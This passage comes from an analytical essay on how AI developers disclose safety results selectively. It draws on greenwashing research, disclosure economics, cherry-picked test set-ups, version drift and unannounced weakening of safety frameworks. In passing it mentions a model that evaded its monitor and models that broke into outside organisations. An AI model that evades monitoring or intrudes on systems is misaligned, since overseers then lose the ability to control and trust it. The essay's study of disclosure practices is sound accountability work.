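Trucost had to make similar choices, for example when it counted a family of refrigerant gases as one indicator, but it made them once and applied them to every company in the 2016 study. Even a questionable list allows a fair comparison between two cement makers if both are judged by it. AI developers each choose what goes into their system cards, and a critic who wants to count omissions has to invent a list that the developer can reject.

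### The lists that exist

Several groups have published lists that might fill the gap. To reproduce the greenwashing score, a list would have to give every test a weight and name it precisely enough for two readers to agree on whether a developer had reported it. The existing lists mostly contain other things, such as policy commitments, broad topics, or details that a developer should report about any test it publishes.

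*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The detailed criteria let the researchers count what was missing. They found, for instance, that most developers' frameworks contain almost nothing about looking for unidentified risks.

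However, the criteria apply to commitments in a safety framework, not to evaluations of a model. A developer could earn full marks for promising to test for biological misuse and then publish a system card that reports no such test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

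They also calculated that a company matching the best of its rivals on every criterion would score only 54 percent. A list for system cards could be made the same way, by combining every test that any developer has reported. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the documentation of 28 models into trading cards, encourages readers to compare developers and look for gaps. Developers would find it hard to call the combined list unrealistic, because a competitor would already have run each test on it. But the list would omit any danger that no developer tests for.

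Other proposals set out what a developer should report about a test. STREAM, for example, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It helps readers interpret a test that a developer has published, but if the developer ran no test, or ran one without disclosing it, there is no report to assess.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) have the same aim for evaluations of all kinds. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, listed the details that should accompany a result, and built a tool that checks published results for some of them. The tool covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. About 96.5 percent of the entries lacked at least one basic setting that another laboratory would need to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same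 measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold about half the time.

The tool starts from published results and does not specify which benchmarks should be among them. Reuel and colleagues write that developers report an inconsistent set of evaluations, which leaves gaps that are "extremely difficult to define".

A template with a similar name, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), gets slightly closer. It is a short form with separate sections for capability and safety results. Dhar and colleagues filled it in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model. The form lists 63 languages and 11 capability benchmarks, but every safety box is marked "N.A", so a reader can see that something is missing, though not how much. Their form for another model, OLMo-2, has a single safety benchmark with a score of 80.6, which is enough to fill the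 section. They also say that a report should not require evaluations that need too much computing power. This is sensible for a small laboratory, but it means that the form can't serve as a list of required tests.

The closest match is Mamirov, Azmain and Wang's *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which has both topics and weights. Its two safety sections contain 14 topics worth 45 points out of 100. The invented system card covers six of them: refusals (1 point), jailbreaks (4), hallucinations (4), sycophancy (2), bias (3) and cyber risk (5), which makes 19 points. Its greenwashing score on these 14 topics is therefore:

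**score = 6/14 − 19/45 = 0.43 − 0.42 = 0.01**

So a card that looked selective against one list and the opposite against another looks neutral against a published one, but that is hardly a reason to trust the third result. The published list's weights reflect which disclosures the researchers think matter most, whereas Trucost derived its weights from estimates of damage. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together get 5 points, only one more than hallucinations, and an analyst worried about catastrophes would reject that weighting. Even the number of items is unclear, since the text describes 23 subsections and the table has 36 rows.

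The Atlas also measures how fully a developer documents a topic. Three language models read what they can find online and vote on whether the developer covers the topic in detail, superficially or not at all. A full description of one easy biological test would earn the same credit as a full description of ten hard ones.

| List | What it lists | Does it weight its items? |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 commitments that a safety framework could contain | Yes, but they are commitments, not tests |
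| STREAM | Details to report about a chemical or biological evaluation | Sets no weights between different tests |
| Reuel and colleagues | Details to report about any evaluation | Sets no weights between different tests |
| Dhar and colleagues | Details to report, under headings for capability and safety | Sets no weights between different tests |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Topics that a developer's documentation should cover | Yes, by the researchers' judgment |

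None of them names the tests that a frontier developer should run, partly because tests become less informative over time. Arsenic was as poisonous in 2007 as in 2004, so Trucost could keep it on the list. But if an official list had included ExploitBench, the hacking test on which OpenAI's Astra got full marks, developers could have kept reporting it long after it stopped being much use to readers. And if an official test were public, developers could train their models to do well on it.

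A list of dangers would stay current longer than a list of tests, because dangers such as help with biological weapons will remain a concern whichever tests measure them. But a list of dangers would let the developer choose the tests.

### Counting models with no published result

A study can avoid most of these difficulties by counting only how often developers publish any safety result at all. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published such a count for Chinese developers. According to the Indian Express, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of those results were available by launch day.

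The researchers accepted a result on any of several subjects, such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not accept a general statement that the company had tested the model. Such a statement gives readers nothing to check. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic-language report on the study.

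In effect, the reference list has one item, "at least one safety result", much like the list in Xia's study of environmental penalties. But Xia's team knew from government records that the penalties existed, while SemiAnalysis had no record of which tests the developers had run and warned that they could have tested their models privately. The count therefore measures publication and can't show how much testing took place.

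The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as a release. SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to its smaller or modified versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published a thorough report on the largest would score one out of ten, but if it had released only the largest, the same report would give it a perfect record. SemiAnalysis advised against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name their versions and sizes differently. The figure of 857 also includes 116 research models, which many people might not expect to come with a safety report.

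The news reports leave 13 models unaccounted for. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and adding the 31 gives only 844. Perhaps the developers of the remaining 13 published something that did not meet the definition.

There are no comparable figures for American companies, so the study can't establish that Chinese developers publish less. Its most worrying finding is probably the narrower one that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Few people would dispute such a short list of topics, and these tests matter most for frontier models.

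### What a list of topics would miss

Even if everyone agreed on a list of topics, a developer could report accurately on all of them and still mislead readers through its choice of which result to publish, what to compare it with, or which version of the model to test.

A test result depends on the *set-up*, which includes the wording of the instructions, the tools the model can use and the number of attempts it gets. Say that a model has a 30 percent chance of passing a safety test in any one set-up, and that the results are independent. If the developer tries five set-ups and publishes the best result, the chance that it will have a pass to publish is:

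**1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83**

The system card would truthfully state that the model had passed. A developer that published the worst of the five results could report a pass only about 0.2 percent of the time (0.3⁵). In practice, a model that fails in one set-up is likely to fail in similar ones, so the advantage of publishing the best result would be smaller than 83 percent suggests, but still large. Both developers would get the same credit for a list of topics.

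The best-known example concerns capability. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. A company that tries many versions and publishes only the best score tends to rank higher than one that submits a single version, even if their models are equally good.

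Choosing the most extreme result can also be responsible. An attacker will look for whichever set-up works, so a developer that wants to know how dangerous a model could be should report the highest score from any set-up. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that Anthropic gives some dangerous-capability figures as the maximum over several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know how many set-ups the developer tried and how it chose between them.

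Developers also choose what to compare a new model with. If a new model flatters users in 10 percent of test conversations, and two older models did so in 15 percent and 8 percent, the developer can truthfully report either that flattery has fallen by a third or that it has risen by a quarter. If it can pick a different older model for each comparison, it can often make the new one look better on every measure.

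thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) alleges that Google did this in its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. He writes that the report compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins, and he considers sycophancy the clearest case. He also thinks that Argon is a substantial advance and praises Google for publishing such a long report, so he isn't hostile to it in general. Still, this is one critic's reading, and there may be a less suspicious explanation for some of the choices, such as older models that Google never ran on a newer test. Google could settle the question by publishing the results for both older models on every measure.

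The choice of comparison matters more when a developer publishes only the change. The safety table in Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives percentage changes from an earlier model, such as −0.33 percent for breaches of its text safety policies. Readers can see that the rate of breaches barely changed, but they can't tell whether it was high or low.

A result may also describe a model that nobody uses any more. Developers often change a hosted model after release by training it further, adjusting its filters or rewriting the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, and customers may see the same name throughout. DeepSeek's documentation shows that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

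Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could connect published safety results with the models that customers were getting. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on topics such as version names and change logs. One rater scored the companies from public documents and ordinary customer access, recording a source and a quotation for each answer. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently.

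| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Names the exact version that it tested | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the version in use is the one it tested | 0 |

OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request dated versions, such as the one of 7 August 2025, but the card does not specify which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic is the partial exception in the table. It gives its recent models fixed identifiers and stated that it had run the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version. But some of its figures come from other internal versions, and customers have to trust Anthropic that the model answering them matches its identifier.

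This is mostly not a technical problem. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models for customers, labels each one with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can check later that the model hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall also suggest that developers publish a notice whenever they change a part of the system around the model, such as a filter.

Their scorecard measures what outsiders can establish, so it does not show that any company tested a safe model and then sold a more dangerous one. An update may well make a model safer. But the scorecard shows that readers could have a complete list of evaluations, with a good result for every item, and still not know whether the results applied to the model they were using. The West Virginia team did not have this problem, because the Volkswagens it tested did not change from one day to the next.

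### Safety frameworks and their earlier versions

When a developer revises its safety framework, readers can check the new version against the commitments in the old one to see which have changed. They have no such list for a system card. The developer usually also publishes an account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post, and outsiders can count the important changes it leaves out.

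In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version that could still be found of 12 developers' safety frameworks, along with each developer's own account of its revisions. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. From these, Zhu traced 12 revisions in full, commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

Zhu starts with a statement in the old version, such as a promise to test for a particular danger, and looks for its counterpart in the new one. The commitment may have survived unchanged, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Zhu also records new commitments. A change counts as material if it affects any of six things: the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how binding it is (as when "must" becomes "may"), what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result.

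The last step is to read the developer's account and ask whether someone who had seen nothing else would learn of the change. The account may announce the change clearly. It may announce it partly, by mentioning the general type of commitment but not what happened to it, as when a change log says that procedural commitments have changed. Or it may not mention it at all. Zhu calculates two rates:

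**strict rate = (partly announced + unannounced) / all material changes**

**lenient rate = unannounced / all material changes**

xAI made four of the 12 revisions and published no account of any of them, so they have no rate. The other eight contained 392 material changes. Developers left 118 of these out of their accounts entirely and announced 134 only in part. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64 percent (252 of 392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the complete omissions, is 30 percent.

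On the strict reading, developers were more likely to leave out or vaguely describe changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

| Type of change | Material changes | Not clearly announced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 | 70% |
| New commitment | 151 | 94 | 62% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| All | 392 | 252 | 64% |

One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, for example, used to refer to AI "substantially accelerating" research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, such as by doubling them. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new wording gives outsiders less to check.

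These figures are enough for a rough version of the greenwashing score. Let each material change be an item, and give weight only to the changes that weaken, remove or move a commitment, since those are the ones a developer might prefer readers not to notice. Developers clearly announced 140 of the 392 changes and 57 of the 187 weakenings:

**score = 140/392 − 57/187 = 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.05**

By this measure, developers' accounts are slightly selective, though far less so than the imaginary railway's. The calculation pools six developers and uses crude weights, so losing a promise to pause development counts as no worse than losing one item from a list of things to test. A reader who cared mainly about a few central promises might get a very different score, just as the two analysts got very different scores for the invented system card.

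The result also depends on the size of the items. If a developer weakens three related commitments and mentions the change only in general terms, counting commitments gives three omissions, while counting sections gives one. When Zhu repeated the analysis with whole sections as the items, the strict rate fell from 64 to 49 percent and the lenient rate from 30 to 20 percent.

The most serious weakness of the study is that no human apart from Zhu coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, made the first pass. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Zhu then had Claude repeat the coding three times and re-examined the entries where the results differed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries as a further check. Different versions of Claude may share blind spots, and they were applying rules that Zhu had written. The documents they coded also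 included Anthropic's own frameworks.

The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. On that question, the two checking models' agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Nearly all of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial. The strict rate depends on that distinction and the lenient rate does not, so the finding that developers failed to mention 30 percent of changes in any way is more reliable than the strict finding of 64 percent. The comparison between weakened and strengthened commitments uses the strict reading, so it is uncertain for the same reason.

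That comparison also rests on only 54 strengthened commitments, and changes made in the same revision are not independent. It is somewhat reassuring that weakenings were less clearly announced than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first. Zhu offers no view on motive, since the people who write a change log may simply be proudest of what they have added. There is also no figure for other industries to show whether 64 percent is high.

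Anthropic has shown that a developer can do much better. For five of its seven revisions, it published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every alteration to the text. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, and its account of that revision made only 28 of the 86 material changes clear. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

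A redline can't reveal a commitment that no version contained. The earlier framework is a good list of what a developer once promised, but a developer that promised little at the start has little to remove. xAI's missing accounts are a further limit, because there is no rate to calculate for a company that explains nothing.

Readers could apply the same method to system cards by checking which evaluations in a developer's previous card are missing from its latest one. They would have to allow for good reasons to drop a test, such as every recent model getting full marks on it. Even so, the developer would find it hard to object to the list of expected evaluations, because it comes from the developer's own card.

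## What a developer's silence tells outsiders

When a developer's new system card omits a test that was in the last one, readers have to decide how to interpret the omission. The developer may have disliked the result or may not have run the test. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more than their customers, and have worked out when a customer should assume the worst about information a seller leaves out.

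### When everyone knows that there is a result

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers can easily count the apples afterwards. If the seller puts no number on the box, buyers should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six.

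In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Smith reasons step by step about students who may show or hide their grades. The same reasoning applies to a safety test scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Suppose every score is equally likely, everyone knows the developer ran the test, and the developer wants outsiders to think as well of its model as possible. If outsiders assumed that a silent developer had an average score, 0.5, every developer with a higher score would publish. Silence would then mean a score between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so developers with more than 0.25 would publish too. The next round lowers the average to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

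Grossman showed that a seller should voluntarily disclose its product's quality even when it has no competitors and buyers have no experience of the product. On this account, a law against lying would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result and explicitly assumed that buyers can check both what a salesman reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know". Someone reading a system card can't check that statement. Milgrom suggested studying sellers who might have more or less information than buyers could verify, but did not pursue the idea.

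He did examine buyers who can take in only some of the information. The seller then reports as many of the most favourable results as buyers can absorb, and sensible buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose that a developer has ten independent results, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and puts the best three in the summary of a very long system card. Those three would typically be about 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73. A reader who knows that there were ten can infer that the other seven average about 0.36, and so that all ten average about 0.5, while a reader who thinks that there were only three would put the average at 0.82.

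### When there may be no result

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the company's future earnings. His explanation, which Jung and Kwon developed in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), is that investors don't know whether the managers have any information, so silence could mean bad news or no information. For example, according to *Not Only What But also When*, companies need not publish drug trial results promptly before the drug is approved, so investors may not know whether a silent company has its results yet.

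For the safety test, let p be the chance that the developer never ran it, and suppose that a developer in this position can't prove it. A developer that did run the test publishes any score above some threshold T and conceals any score below it. Among all developers, a fraction p are silent because they have no score. As far as anyone knows, their models are average, at 0.5. Another fraction, (1 − p)T, are silent because they are hiding a score between 0 and T, which averages T/2. A reader's best estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two groups:

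**estimate after silence = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]**

This estimate has to equal T. If it were higher, developers with scores slightly above T would do better by keeping quiet, and if it were lower, developers with scores slightly below T would do better by publishing. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives:

**(1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, so T = √p / (1 + √p)**

By the same formula, the chance that a developer is silent is √p, and the share of silent developers hiding a score is 1 − √p.

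| Chance that no test was run (p) | Scores that developers conceal | Chance of silence | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% | |
| 0.04 | Worst 17% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.25 | Worst 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.64 | Worst 44% | 80% | 20% |

If outsiders see even a 4 percent chance that a developer skipped the test, a developer that ran it can hide the worst sixth of possible scores. More doubt about whether developers ran the test lets them hide more scores, but it also makes any one silent developer less likely to be hiding something. The score below which developers stay silent never rises above 0.5, because a developer with an above-average score always does better by publishing it.

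Readers who reason this way are right about silent developers on average. When p is 0.25, they estimate a silent developer's score at 0.33, which is the true average for that group. Developers hiding scores below 0.33 gain at the expense of those that ran no test, whose models readers rate at 0.33 instead of 0.5.

The value of p depends on how much outsiders know about which tests exist. Smith doubts that Dye's explanation fits companies that decline to forecast their earnings, since a company almost certainly has some useful information about them. A frontier developer would likewise almost certainly have some idea whether its flagship model can break into computers, so a reader should suspect a bad result if the system card omits that subject. The same goes for a test that the developer reported for its previous model, unless there was an obvious reason to drop it. But outsiders can't know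 whether a developer has tested for an unusual danger that no published list mentions. For most possible tests, p is therefore high, and a missing result means little. The same doubt applies to the silent Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's count.

### Results that could help an attacker

A developer is sometimes right to stay silent. If it discovers a sequence of questions that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it shouldn't publish the sequence. Congress restricted access to chemical plants' worst-case scenarios in 1999 for a similar reason.

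Smith notes that a manager who has information but can't credibly convey it has the same effect on the theory as one who has none. A developer that must keep a result secret is in much the same position. If there is a chance s that security would prevent it from publishing a result, good or bad, p in the formula becomes:

**p + (1 − p)s**

With p and s both at 0.2, the total is 0.36. The developer can then hide the worst 37.5 percent of scores, up from 31 percent without the security reason. Readers can't distinguish a developer that is silent for security from one that is hiding a bad score, so each honest use of the security reason makes dishonest uses easier.

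Security reasons probably apply more often to bad results, though, because there is little to hide about a model that failed to help with a weapon. Suppose everyone knows the test was run, and security prevents publication of a quarter of the scores in the bottom half and none in the top half. Readers who think it through will then know that even a developer that truthfully cites security scored in the bottom half. By the same algebra, developers that are free to publish now withhold only the worst sixth of scores, instead of the worst third.

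Developers can also often separate a result from the details that make it dangerous. An attacker learns little from a score compared with the prompts that produced it, so security is a better reason for omitting the prompts than the score. It also matters who decides what to leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one arrangement in which evaluators work inside a developer and keep editorial control, while the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. Readers could then attribute the gaps to someone other than the developer. If the evaluators published nothing, outsiders couldn't judge the scope of their review or its conclusions.

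Rivalry gives developers another reason for silence. In a model by Verrecchia that Smith also sets out, publishing costs the company something, for example because competitors learn from it. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the cost is c, the company conceals every score below 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of scores stay hidden even though everyone knows the developer has a score. Readers can't tell whether a developer is exaggerating the cost.

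### Punishing a half-truth

In these models nobody investigates the silent company. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, add a campaign group that can investigate, and define greenwash as selective disclosure. Their company has two activities, each of which is either a success or a failure for the environment. Its managers don't always learn the results, and they can keep quiet but can't lie. If the company reports a success without accounting for both activities, the campaigners investigate. With probability α they prove that it was hiding a failure and impose a cost P on it, perhaps through a boycott.

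Lyon and Maxwell assume that activists do nothing to a company that reports nothing, because it has made no claim, and they think this is realistic. BP often advertised its efforts on global warming, and activists denounced it at the Johannesburg Earth Summit in 2002, while Exxon, one of the loudest climate sceptics, attracted less of their attention. Something similar happens with AI developers. Google's long safety report for Gemini 4 Argon gave thezvi plenty to criticise, while xAI published no accounts of the revisions to its safety framework that Zhu could check for omissions.

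If a success is worth u to the company and a failure is worth d, the most that it could gain by hiding a failure is u − d. Greenwash therefore never pays once:

**αP ≥ u − d**

A company that stops greenwashing doesn't necessarily tell the whole truth, however. Suppose that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, that each activity has an 80 percent chance of success, and that the managers learn each result half the time. This time they know of one success and one failure, so the company's true value is 1. Lyon and Maxwell's formulas give the value of each possible report to the company, after any expected penalty:

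| What the company reports | With no penalty | With an expected penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The success and the failure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the success | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 1.33 | 1.27 |

(Saying nothing has a different value in each column because investors adjust to what they expect companies to do.) Without a penalty, the company reports only the success. With a penalty, it reports nothing, because investors think well of it and assume that it probably has no news. The public still doesn't hear about the failure, and now doesn't hear about the success either. Lyon and Maxwell write that the threat of a backlash can cause such companies to "clam up".

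The penalty works better on other companies. If each activity had only a 40 percent chance of success, investors would expect little from a silent company, so a company with mixed results would do better by reporting both. The original company would also report both if its managers learned each result 90 percent of the time, because investors would then treat silence as a sign of failure and value the company at only 0.57. In general, when the penalty is high enough to stop greenwash, a company with mixed results reports everything if each activity's chance of success is below 1/(2 − θ), where θ is the chance that managers learn a result. That limit is 67 percent when θ is 0.5 and 91 percent when θ is 0.9.

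The AI developer most likely to respond to criticism by publishing less would therefore be one with a good reputation and incomplete knowledge of its own models. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies also have no reason to improve that knowledge, because being known as well informed only makes their silence look worse. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that real companies benefit from good records in other ways, such as better internal control.

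Anthropic roughly fitted the description in July 2026, with the highest-scoring safety framework and months of unreviewed test logs. Yet it responded to OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face by searching the logs and publishing what it found. Similarly, after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, other large oil companies as well as Exxon gave more space to the environment in their annual reports, and the industry average doubled, according to a study that Lyon and Maxwell cite. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to greater scrutiny of the whole industry, which raises α for every company in it. Anthropic's α may have been close to 1 by the time it published, since it had already notified the organisations its models had broken into.

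Lyon and Maxwell also argue that campaigners can't wait and punish the company later. By then everyone can see that an activity failed, but not whether the managers knew at the time. An AI accident would leave the same doubt, because a dangerous model might have surprised its developer too. The argument is a little too strong, because old records sometimes survive. DuPont's files showed what it had known about PFOA, although it took a lawsuit to get them.

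### The break-even chance of detection

The condition for greenwash gives a simple rule of thumb. If leaving out a bad result gains a developer 1 and exposure would cost it 10, the omission pays on average as long as:

**10α < 1, or α < 10 percent**

This is an upper limit because it assumes the largest possible gain, and already suspicious readers give the company less credit. In the example above, a company facing a cost of 10 would stop greenwashing entirely once the chance of exposure passed about 5 percent. The limit is still useful when nobody knows how suspicious readers are.

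The chance of exposure, α, varies widely between omissions. When a developer releases a model without a system card, anyone can see it is missing, so α is close to 1 and a loss slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter the omission. If the developer publishes a card but leaves out one internal test, perhaps only a few employees know.

| Chance of exposure | Cost needed to deter an omission that gains 1 |
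|---|---|
| 100% (a missing system card) | 1 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% (perhaps an unreported internal test) | 100 |

The 1 percent is only a guess. Employees do talk to journalists, though Mills's report contained no test results. Exposure can also come too late to matter much to the people who made the decision, as it may have at DuPont.

Public pressure works best against the omissions that are easiest to see. A developer that gives in to it can publish a system card but leave out its worst test result, which does it far less harm than publishing everything.

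Lyon and Maxwell assume that total silence goes unpunished. This assumption fits AI developers less well when they release a model without a card, because critics can easily punish them without having to prove what they knew. It fits much better when a developer uses a model only internally, since hardly anyone expects a card.

### Readers who don't assume the worst

All these models assume that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Many readers of a system card won't notice that a test is missing, let alone work out what its absence implies.

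The safety test can show how much this matters. Suppose that everyone could know that the developer ran it, so p is 0, but a share n of the audience takes silence to mean an average score of 0.5. The rest reason correctly and estimate T/2. If the developer cares about the average opinion, its threshold is:

**T = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × T/2, so T = n / (1 + n)**

If half the audience is naive, the developer conceals the worst third of scores, the same share it would conceal if there were a 25 percent chance that it had run no test. The naive half overestimates silent developers, assuming they average 0.5 when they average 0.17.

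Some indirect evidence suggests that real audiences are naive. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2007 survey in which TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, examined 1,018 products sold with environmental claims in large North American shops. All but one made claims that were false or risked misleading shoppers. The most common fault, found in 57 percent of the products, was to advertise one green feature and ignore others that might matter more. Companies would have little reason to print such claims if shoppers assumed the worst about everything the label left out. However, regulators and researchers probably read AI developers' system cards more sceptically than shoppers read packaging.

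The models also assume that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. Some companies understate their environmental achievements, which researchers call brownwashing. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* quotes Lyon's conclusion that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". A high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator and impress an investor, so a developer might publish it to please investors or hide it to keep regulators calm. A reader who doesn't know which audience the developer had in mind can't tell what its silence means.

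Smith also cites research finding that companies forecast bad news more often than these models can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits if they withhold it. Either motive could explain why Anthropic published the rate at which Mythos 5.1 evaded its monitor. A developer that has been candid before may deserve more benefit of the doubt when it is silent, but it also has more credibility to exploit.

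Finally, a company's silence may be unintentional. Zhu suggests that the people who write a change log may record only the changes they had in mind. This would leave gaps in odd places, but the gaps wouldn't favour the developer. Inattention therefore doesn't easily explain why developers seem to announce weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones, though the evidence for that pattern is uncertain.

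## Which findings about scrutiny apply to AI developers

A company that fears exposure can report its failures along with its successes, or it can stop reporting, as some companies do in Lyon and Maxwell's model. The best-known evidence on how often real companies do each is a 2016 greenwashing study in which Marquis, Toffel and a co-author scored the environmental reports of 4,750 companies.

### What the 2016 study found

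Before the study, researchers had reasons to expect either clean companies or heavy polluters to report more fully. Clean companies have little to hide, and accounting theorists often assume that companies volunteer only what improves their reputation. But heavy polluters attract more attention from people who could catch them misleading the public. Marquis and Toffel cite research that found that oil companies with poor social responsibility ratings attracted more attention when they had a spill.

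The data favoured the argument about attention. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. A draft of the article gives the size of the difference, after adjusting for such things as sales, industry and national income. A company whose estimated damage was one standard deviation above the average (a standard deviation measures how widely the companies are spread) had a selective disclosure score 0.101 lower. The scores themselves had a standard deviation of 0.23, so the difference amounts to nearly half of one:

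**0.101 / 0.23 = 0.44**

Marquis and Toffel measured scrutiny in each country by counting member organisations of the International Union for Conservation of Nature per million inhabitants. They used Freedom House's ratings of civil liberties and political rights to measure the freedom to criticise companies. Neither measure had a detectable direct effect on how selectively companies reported. But the gap in selective reporting between heavy and light polluters was wider in countries with more environmental groups, and in countries with stronger civil liberties. This is probably because campaigners concentrate on the worst polluters, so the number of campaigners in a country has little effect on an ordinary company.

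Exposure to other countries' expectations also seemed to matter. Companies in more globalised countries disclosed less selectively, by about the same margin as for damage, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Marquis and Toffel handled missing data differently. Companies that earned a larger share of their sales abroad were only very slightly less selective, and data on foreign sales were missing for 3,224 of the 4,750 companies.

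Companies with shares on a foreign stock exchange had an average score of −0.106, compared with −0.051 for the rest. Both scores are negative, which means both groups leaned towards reporting their heavier impacts, and the companies listed abroad did so more. The draft's description of the other companies as engaging in selective disclosure "nearly twice as much" is therefore misleading. The difference of 0.055 is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou add in their summary for general readers, *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, that heavy polluters listed abroad had especially low scores.

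All of these results are correlations, and scrutiny isn't the only possible cause. Part of the main result could come from the way the score works. Imagine a bank and a cement maker that each have ten relevant indicators and report only their greenhouse gases. If those gases cause 20 percent of the bank's damage and 80 percent of the cement maker's, the scores are:

**bank: 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10**

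**cement maker: 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70**

The cement maker looks far less selective, although both companies made the same decision. Marquis and Toffel compare companies within broad industry groups, which should remove much of this effect but probably not all, because industries in the same group can pollute in different ways.

The result also hasn't displaced the older expectation that poor environmental performers publicise good news and hide bad news. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) calls this a prevailing view and cites the 2016 study beside it. The view and the result are compatible, because some heavy polluters may greenwash even if they do so less than other companies on average.

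The study measured how balanced companies' reports were and did not examine whether scrutiny made the companies pollute less. Even if its results applied fully to AI developers, they would suggest only that scrutiny makes system cards more candid, not that it makes models safer.

### An argument from polluters to AI developers

Someone who wanted to apply the study to AI could argue as follows:

1. AI developers disclose selectively.
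2. Outsiders can detect it when they do.
3. Detection is costly for the developer.
4. Companies that expect costly detection disclose more fully.

If all four are true, more scrutiny should make AI developers disclose more fully. The 2016 study supports only the last one, and only for other industries.

### Do AI developers disclose selectively?

The best evidence that findings about scrutiny apply to AI developers is Zhu's finding that developers seemed to announce weakened safety commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. Another example is Meta's private testing of many model versions before it released Llama 4. In both cases, outsiders compared what the company had said with a separate record and found something a developer would rather readers didn't notice.

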